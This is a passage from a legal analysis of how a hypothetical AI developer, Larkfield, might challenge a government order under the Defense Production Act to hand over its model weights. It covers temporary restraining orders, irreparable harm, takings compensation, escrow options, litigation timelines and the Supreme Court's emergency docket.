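Hegseth's warning in February that he might invoke the DPA almost certainly would not have counted as a final decision. He had not chosen a power, set the terms of an order or issued one, so a judge would have had to guess what he might demand. Larkfield could argue that a threat already hurts it by frightening investors and customers, but harm alone does not make a decision final.

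A social media post can be a threat or a decision, depending on its content and what officials do about it. If the Commerce Secretary posted that Larkfield "must deliver Wren by Friday" under the DPA, and officials arrived to collect it, the government could hardly call the post an opinion. A post promising "strong action" soon would be much harder to challenge. Judge Lin blocked the posts by Trump and Hegseth but rejected a claim against agencies that had taken only interim steps. Larkfield should keep records of any emails or calls in which officials treat a post as binding.

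### The June order that no court reviewed

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the clearest recent example of one that escaped review. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license and takes effect without public rulemaking. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

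Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulation on military-intelligence users (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)). The law firm called the order's treatment of remote access novel. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that power.

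The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

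Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on June 23 because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had thanked the administration for working with it on the problem, according to Taiwan's SUN MEDIA (2026).

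The government then lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It withdrew the remaining restrictions four days later, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

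If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a company's case and erased the lower court's ruling because the State Department had ended, during the appeal, its policy of denying the company's applications for arms export licenses. Challengers can sometimes avoid such a dismissal. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court required the government to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct.

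If the government withdrew the copy order after receiving the weights, Larkfield's case would not be moot, because officials would still have the file and a judge could order them to delete it. If the government withdrew the order before delivery, Larkfield would no longer have to hand over the weights, but the meaning of "allocate" would remain uncertain.

### Pressure without an order

Officials may never need to sign a copy order if a credible threat is enough to make a company comply. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, wrote that a potential power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law" (quoted by Rozenshtein). When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. The threat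 did not work on Anthropic, which is some evidence that a determined company can resist, but a smaller developer might not take the risk.

Export controls would give the government strong leverage. Rozenshtein thinks export law covers weights more naturally than any other part of a model, and a control on them could stop a developer's own foreign researchers from working with them. An official could therefore offer not to restrict Larkfield's researchers if it deposited a copy of Wren with the government. The law does not let Commerce demand that copy, but Larkfield would be choosing between a quiet agreement and the loss of part of its research team, and it would have no final order to challenge in court.

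The Constitution limits some informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. Larkfield could rely on that ruling if officials threatened it for criticizing military AI. The ruling would help much less if officials gave a military reason for wanting the weights and didn't mention the company's views.

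Section 707 may make it easier to give in. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because it put military work first, often under informal pressure from officials rather than a formal priority order. A jury awarded Eastern damages, but in 1976 the Fifth Circuit threw out the award and held that the DPA's protection could cover compliance with informal demands. That is one old decision about delayed aircraft, and another court might not extend it to a voluntary transfer of trade secrets. A cautious developer that had decided to cooperate might therefore ask the government for a formal order to be sure of the protection.

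## Temporary orders, irreversible copying and appeals

Even if Larkfield sues promptly, it needs a judge to act before Friday's deadline. A court could take months to decide what "allocate" means, so Larkfield would first have to seek a temporary order. If the judge denies it and Larkfield has to deliver the weights, winning the case a year later may not help much.

### The orders a judge can issue

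A temporary restraining order (TRO) is the quickest kind of temporary order. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one within hours and, in a real emergency, without first hearing the other side. A TRO issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other side agrees. The loser usually can't appeal a TRO, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court let the government challenge one that protected education grants, because that order worked much like an injunction.

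A preliminary injunction can last until final judgment. The judge must give the government notice and a chance to respond, and either side can appeal the decision immediately.

As an alternative to an injunction, section 705 of the APA (5 U.S.C. § 705) lets a reviewing court "postpone the effective date of an agency action" or preserve the parties' rights until it finishes its review. An injunction commands officials, while a section 705 stay suspends the copy order itself, so Larkfield would have no duty to deliver a copy while the stay lasts. The stay might be unavailable if the President signed the order, and it would not stop officials from sending a new order to the cloud company that stores Wren.

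Larkfield would do best to ask for both. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California combined similar remedies in her final ruling for Anthropic. She canceled the supply chain designation and approved an injunction, because canceling the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from resuming President Trump's ban.

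Rule 65 also requires a company that wins a TRO or preliminary injunction to post security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. In March 2025 the White House told government lawyers to request bonds routinely. Judges set the amount, and in suits against the government they often choose a token sum. That would be sensible here, since no one can calculate what a three-week wait for the weights would cost the military. A judge who tried to could require millions, which a large developer could post but a small one might not be able to. Section 705 doesn't require a bond, though it lets the court impose conditions.

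### What each side must prove

The Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and judges use much the same test for TROs and section 705 stays. The party asking must show four things:

- It will probably win the case.
- It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favors it.
- The order is in the public interest.

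*Nken v. Holder* (2009) governs requests to suspend a ruling or an order during review. The factors are similar, but the applicant needs a "strong showing" on the law, and the first two factors matter most. When the government is a party, the last two merge. The trial judge's first ruling is very important because the party seeking to suspend it bears the burden. Once Larkfield has an injunction, the government must satisfy *Nken* to have it suspended.

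Larkfield has a good argument on the first factor, because copying a file does not divide up a supply. That factor would be easier to meet in the Ninth Circuit, where a party need only raise "serious questions" about the law if the hardships tip sharply in its favor and it satisfies the other factors. The government would answer that judges should not delay the military over a question no court has settled.

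A court might also avoid the legal question. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic's challenge raised "novel and difficult questions" with almost no precedent, and refused a stay without discussing who was likely to win. A court could refuse Larkfield a stay in the same way, even if Larkfield's reading of the statute is strong.

### Whether a delivery can be undone

Harm is irreparable if a later ruling can't reverse it and money can't adequately make up for it. Courts often readily accept that losing a trade secret meets this test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency using and publishing test data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court explained that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. Once others have the data or may use it, the holder "has lost his property interest", even though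 Monsanto could still use the data itself. Larkfield would quote this passage when the government points out that the company keeps its original file.

Government lawyers have made the same argument to protect the government's own secrets. In *Providence Journal v. FBI* (1979), the First Circuit suspended an order to release records of FBI surveillance to a newspaper, because releasing them would have made a meaningful appeal impossible.

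The government would first reply that it can keep the weights secret. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, and the Pentagon could classify its copy. Justice O'Connor's separate opinion in *Monsanto* supports this reply in part. She distinguished publication from use within an agency, which would not affect the company's position in foreign markets. In a dispute between private companies, *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), the Second Circuit similarly refused to presume irreparable harm where a rival wanted to use a trade secret without spreading it, since damages will often cover that loss.

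A leak is also only a possibility, and *Winter* requires probable harm. Larkfield would therefore be wise not to rest its case on predictions about theft. Its stronger argument is that the harm occurs at delivery, even if no leak follows, because Larkfield then loses control over who runs Wren, for what purpose, and with which safeguards.

The government could next argue that a judge can order officials to delete the copy if Larkfield wins. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Internal Revenue Service had already obtained the church's tapes. The Supreme Court held that the appeal could continue because a judge could still order the agency to destroy or return its copies. But the Court called this a partial remedy. It could remedy very little in the case of weights, because officials might have trained other models on Wren's answers before the order, and deleting the original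 file would leave those models intact.

*Nken* gives reason for caution about official assurances. The Court held that deportation is not automatically irreparable, partly because government lawyers had described a policy of bringing people back if they won their appeals. In 2012 the government wrote to the Court to correct that description. A lawyer who promises in good faith that officials will delete Wren could be mistaken in the same way.

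### Payment and the problem of authority

The government's best reply is that it can pay the owner. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for taking private property, but not in advance, and an owner can usually sue for it afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act of 1887. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court threw out an injunction for this reason. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court repeated that courts have "no basis to enjoin" a taking while an adequate way to obtain compensation exists.

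The rule can apply even when officials skip a procedural step. In *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932), a landowner tried to stop a federal flood control project because the government had not begun formal proceedings to acquire his land. The U.S. Supreme Court refused an injunction because he could sue for the same compensation. The government would argue that a court should also refuse Larkfield an injunction, since money could compensate it for the weights even if they are worth billions.

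But *Monsanto* described the rule as applying to takings "duly authorized by law". Congress had authorized the pesticide program and the flood project, while Larkfield's main claim would be that Congress has not authorized the copy order. In *Youngstown*, the steel companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the government argued that they could recover any losses in the Court of Claims. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted this, because earlier cases suggested that the government does not owe compensation when officials take property unlawfully. The Court also said that the damage from running someone else's business would be hard or impossible to measure, and it upheld the injunction.

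The first of those reasons has since weakened. In *Del-Rio Drilling v. United States* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that owners can recover compensation if officials acted within the general scope of their duties, even if they misread the law. A Commerce official who misunderstood "allocate" would probably meet that test. Larkfield's lawyers should ask the government to concede that it would owe compensation whether or not the official read the law correctly. If the government refused, it would have difficulty arguing that compensation was adequate.

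The second reason still applies strongly. Larkfield has never sold Wren's weights, so a court would have no past price to use. It would have to value an unrestricted copy held by a buyer that might retrain it, lose it or keep it unused.

Paying a company does not make an order lawful if the DPA doesn't authorize it. A company should therefore first argue that the order exceeds the DPA and ask the court to set it aside under the APA, because if it claims only a taking, it should expect only money. This means the question of harm depends partly on the merits. A judge who thinks the DPA covers the order will tend to see a forced purchase that money can settle, rather than a seizure that officials had no authority to make.

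The D.C. Circuit accepted in April that purely financial losses can be irreparable if a company has no way to recover them. Anthropic met that standard but still lost because the court gave more weight to the military's interests.

### An active conflict and the public interest

The April order, which expressed concern about interfering "during an active military conflict", is the government's best authority on the last two factors. The judges noted that the department depended on Anthropic for regular updates, had recently disagreed with it about permitted uses, and no longer got on with its leaders. The government can also cite *Winter*, in which the Supreme Court assumed that sonar training could injure whales but still lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, because the Navy needed realistic practice in finding submarines.

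Larkfield could answer that both orders would have changed what the military was doing. The stay Anthropic wanted would have kept a disputed supplier in place, and the injunction in *Winter* would have altered exercises at sea. A TRO against the copy order would leave the Pentagon with what it already had. The government would respond that this may not be enough in a war. That argument is serious if officials can describe a specific operation that needs the weights, but much weaker if Larkfield has offered to run the same work on its own machines.

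The public also has an interest in officials staying within the law. In 2021, during the pandemic, the Supreme Court granted an emergency request to end the eviction ban, writing that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends". Lin reached a similar result in August, calling national security a weighty interest but finding no evidence that the measures against Anthropic would avert any specific risk. She also refused to delay her final injunction by a week, as the government had requested, because the government had complied with the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm.

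The D.C. Circuit did not ask for that kind of proof in April. If Larkfield can choose, this difference is a strong reason to sue in California.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

The government might say that its reasons are classified, perhaps because a foreign intelligence service has stolen part of Wren. It could then ask the judge to review the evidence without showing it to Larkfield or its lawyers. IEEPA expressly permits this for decisions made under that act, and so does the part of the DPA that covers foreign investment. Title I of the DPA has no such clause for its orders, but judges have allowed the practice without one.

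Courts have also limited the government's power to withhold evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence before losing its property. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the government must consider less secretive options, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. Larkfield should have a cleared lawyer ready before any order arrives, because a clearance can take months.

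When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it did not rely on the government's secret evidence. A judge in Larkfield's case could also decide the main legal question without such evidence, because classified facts can't change what "allocate" meant in 1950. They may show that the military urgently needs a copy, which matters to the balance of hardships. But if the judge reviews them without Larkfield's lawyers, nobody can point out that, for example, access to the hosted model would meet the same need.

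### Arrangements that buy time

Rule 65 and section 705 both leave room for a judge to order a temporary arrangement instead of simply allowing or blocking the copy. An offer from Larkfield would make such an arrangement easier to order.

The mildest option is to let officials use Wren on Larkfield's own servers. They would have priority over other customers and a separate group of machines, and the weights would stay where they are. A judge could also forbid Larkfield to alter the model or switch it off. Larkfield would keep control of the weights and the military would get most of the model's practical value, although the Pentagon could not put its most secret work on machines it doesn't trust. Courts do something similar in patent and copyright cases, where experts often inspect a company's source code on a computer with no internet connection. Those inspections serve a lawsuit, however,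 so a judge would be extending the practice to military operations.

Sealed escrow would go further. Larkfield would place an encrypted copy in a government data center, while a neutral custodian held the key. If Larkfield's service failed or the judge ruled for the government, officials could have a working model within minutes. If Larkfield won, the custodian would destroy the key, leaving the encrypted file useless. This protects against delay and against a developer that deletes its model. But the custodian becomes a target for thieves, and releasing the key is as irreversible as delivering the weights.

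The nearest precedents involve seized documents. In 2018 a federal judge in New York appointed a retired judge to review files taken from Michael Cohen, President Trump's former lawyer, before prosecutors could read them. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit ended a similar review of documents taken from Trump's Florida home, ruling that the trial judge had no authority to interfere with a criminal investigation. That ruling should carry little weight here because a copy order does not involve a search warrant.

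Requiring Larkfield to deliver the weights but barring the government from using them would protect Larkfield least. The Supreme Court imposed a comparable condition in the steel case: while the government held the mills, it could not change the workers' terms of employment unless the companies and the union agreed. But anyone could see whether steelworkers' pay had changed, whereas officials could run Wren on a closed military network without Larkfield knowing.

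Evidence suggests that people who hold data are tempted to look at it. Federal agents investigating steroids in baseball had a warrant for the drug test records of ten players, took records covering hundreds, and used what they found to seek more warrants. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return the extra material. If a judge insisted that Larkfield deliver the weights, it should ask for a machine with no network connection, tamper-proof logs and an independent monitor. Escrow would be better for both sides unless the military has to run the model immediately.

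### From day 0 to the Supreme Court

The illustrative timeline below uses durations from real cases where they are available, and it assumes that Larkfield wins at every stage.

| Day | What happens | Source of the duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The copy order arrives. Delivery is due on day 4. | Invented |
| 1 | Larkfield sues and requests a TRO. | Assumed |
| 2 | The judge grants the TRO. | A judge ruled within a day in the steel case, though against the companies |
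| 18 | The judge issues a preliminary injunction. | 17 days after filing in Anthropic's California case |
| 25 | The appeals court refuses to suspend it. | 7 days in *Trump v. Illinois*, on National Guard troops |
| 26 | The government applies to the Supreme Court. | The next day in *Trump v. Illinois* |
| 93 | The Supreme Court leaves the injunction in force. | 67 days in *Trump v. Illinois* |
| 111 | The appeals court decides the appeal. | 93 days after the trial court's ruling in the tariff litigation |
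| 286 | The Supreme Court gives its final ruling. | 175 days after the appeals court's ruling in the tariff litigation |

The dates for the Supreme Court's part in the Illinois case come from Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025*. Larkfield's case would take more than nine months, and the weights would have to stay protected throughout. A TRO granted on day 2 for 14 days would expire on day 16, two days before the injunction, so the judge would have to extend it.

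Suppose the appeals court suspends the injunction on day 19 while it considers the government's request. Appeals courts did this within a day in the tariff litigation and on the same day in the steel case. Because the delivery date has passed, Larkfield would have to hand over the weights at once. Transferring a two-terabyte file at ten gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. Even if the appeals court restored the injunction the next morning and the Supreme Court ruled for Larkfield on day 286, the government would have had the model for nearly nine months by then. A court can order tariff refunds, and Truman could return the steel mills, but copying the weights can't be reversed.

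This kind of gap has already affected a case. In November 2025 a judge ordered the government to pay full food stamp benefits. Several states sent the money before Justice Jackson temporarily paused the order on November 7, a pause listed in SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket*.

Larkfield can reduce the danger by planning ahead. Lin delayed her March injunction for a week to let the government seek a stay, and it took effect on April 2, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. Larkfield needs a similar delay if a court suspends its own injunction. It could ask the government to agree that delivery would not fall due until seven days after any suspension. Government lawyers often accept such short pauses to avoid an emergency hearing. If they refused, Larkfield could ask the appeals court for the same delay and have its Supreme Court papers ready before that court ruled.

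The Supreme Court can act quickly to stop a step that can't be reversed. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* in April 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan detainees warned that the government was about to fly them to a prison in El Salvador. Within hours, the Court ordered the government not to remove them. It later extended that protection, noting that the government claimed it could not bring back a man it had deported by mistake. Larkfield could argue that its case is closely comparable because nobody can reliably retrieve copied weights, although the justices would probably give less weight to a company's property than to a person's freedom.

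Depending on such a rescue would be risky. A party that asks the Supreme Court for a new injunction after the lower courts have refused one traditionally has to show that its legal rights are "indisputably clear". Larkfield's reading of "allocate" is good, but it does not meet that standard.

### The government's record on the emergency docket

The Supreme Court handles urgent requests on its emergency docket, which critics call the shadow docket. It usually decides them without oral argument and often without giving reasons. According to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026), the second Trump administration had filed 41 applications by September 28, 2026, as many as in Trump's entire first term. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years.

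The Trump administration has won most of its emergency applications to the Supreme Court. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration's requests* (2025) counted 23 applications decided by October 1, 2025, of which 19 were granted in full and two in part. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* found 21 of 27 orders favorable in the year to January 2026, or 78%. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) put the rate at 80% in March. SCOTUSblog, using a different count, reported 67% for Trump's second term and 31% under Biden.

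Those rates partly reflect which cases the government brings. Its lawyers choose to challenge rulings they think the justices will dislike, and they never asked for an emergency stay of Lin's preliminary injunction. The Bloomberg Law count also leaves out requests that the Court put off, such as the one over Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve Board. The Court left Cook in office for months by postponing its decision until after an argument in January 2026, according to Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)*. In December 2025 the Court also refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois.

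The Court continued to favor the government in late 2026, though not every time. On September 29 it let the government resume deporting people to countries other than their own and did not explain why, according to *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (Vladeck, 2026). In November it allowed border wall construction near Big Bend National Park to restart, according to *SCOTUS Handed Trump a Major Win on Border Security Yesterday* (Charles, 2026). The same month it rejected a Justice Department request to set aside California mail ballots, according to *Supreme Court Weighs in on DOJ Emergency Fight Over CA Mail Ballots* (Van Laar, 2026).

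The 80% figure may overstate Larkfield's risk of losing. Many of the government's wins concerned its own employees, its spending or immigration, where presidents have broad powers and a judge's order interferes with running the executive branch. A demand for a private company's property looks more like the steel seizure. Still, the numbers are a good reason for Larkfield to expect an application from the government and to build a trial record that explains plainly why a delivered copy can't be taken back.

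*Trump v. CASA*, decided in June 2025, would make little difference to Larkfield's case. The Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from enforcing a policy even against people who have not sued. It suspended several such injunctions against Trump's order on birthright citizenship. Larkfield would be asking a judge to protect only itself. The injunction could still cover the cloud company that stores Wren, because Larkfield would get no real relief if officials could get the file from that company.

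*CASA* would matter more if the government sent the same order to five developers and only one of them sued. An injunction for that company would not protect the other four, which would have to file their own cases before their own deadlines. *CASA* left open whether a court can set aside a regulation for everyone under the APA, but developers that each received a separate letter would have no shared regulation to challenge.
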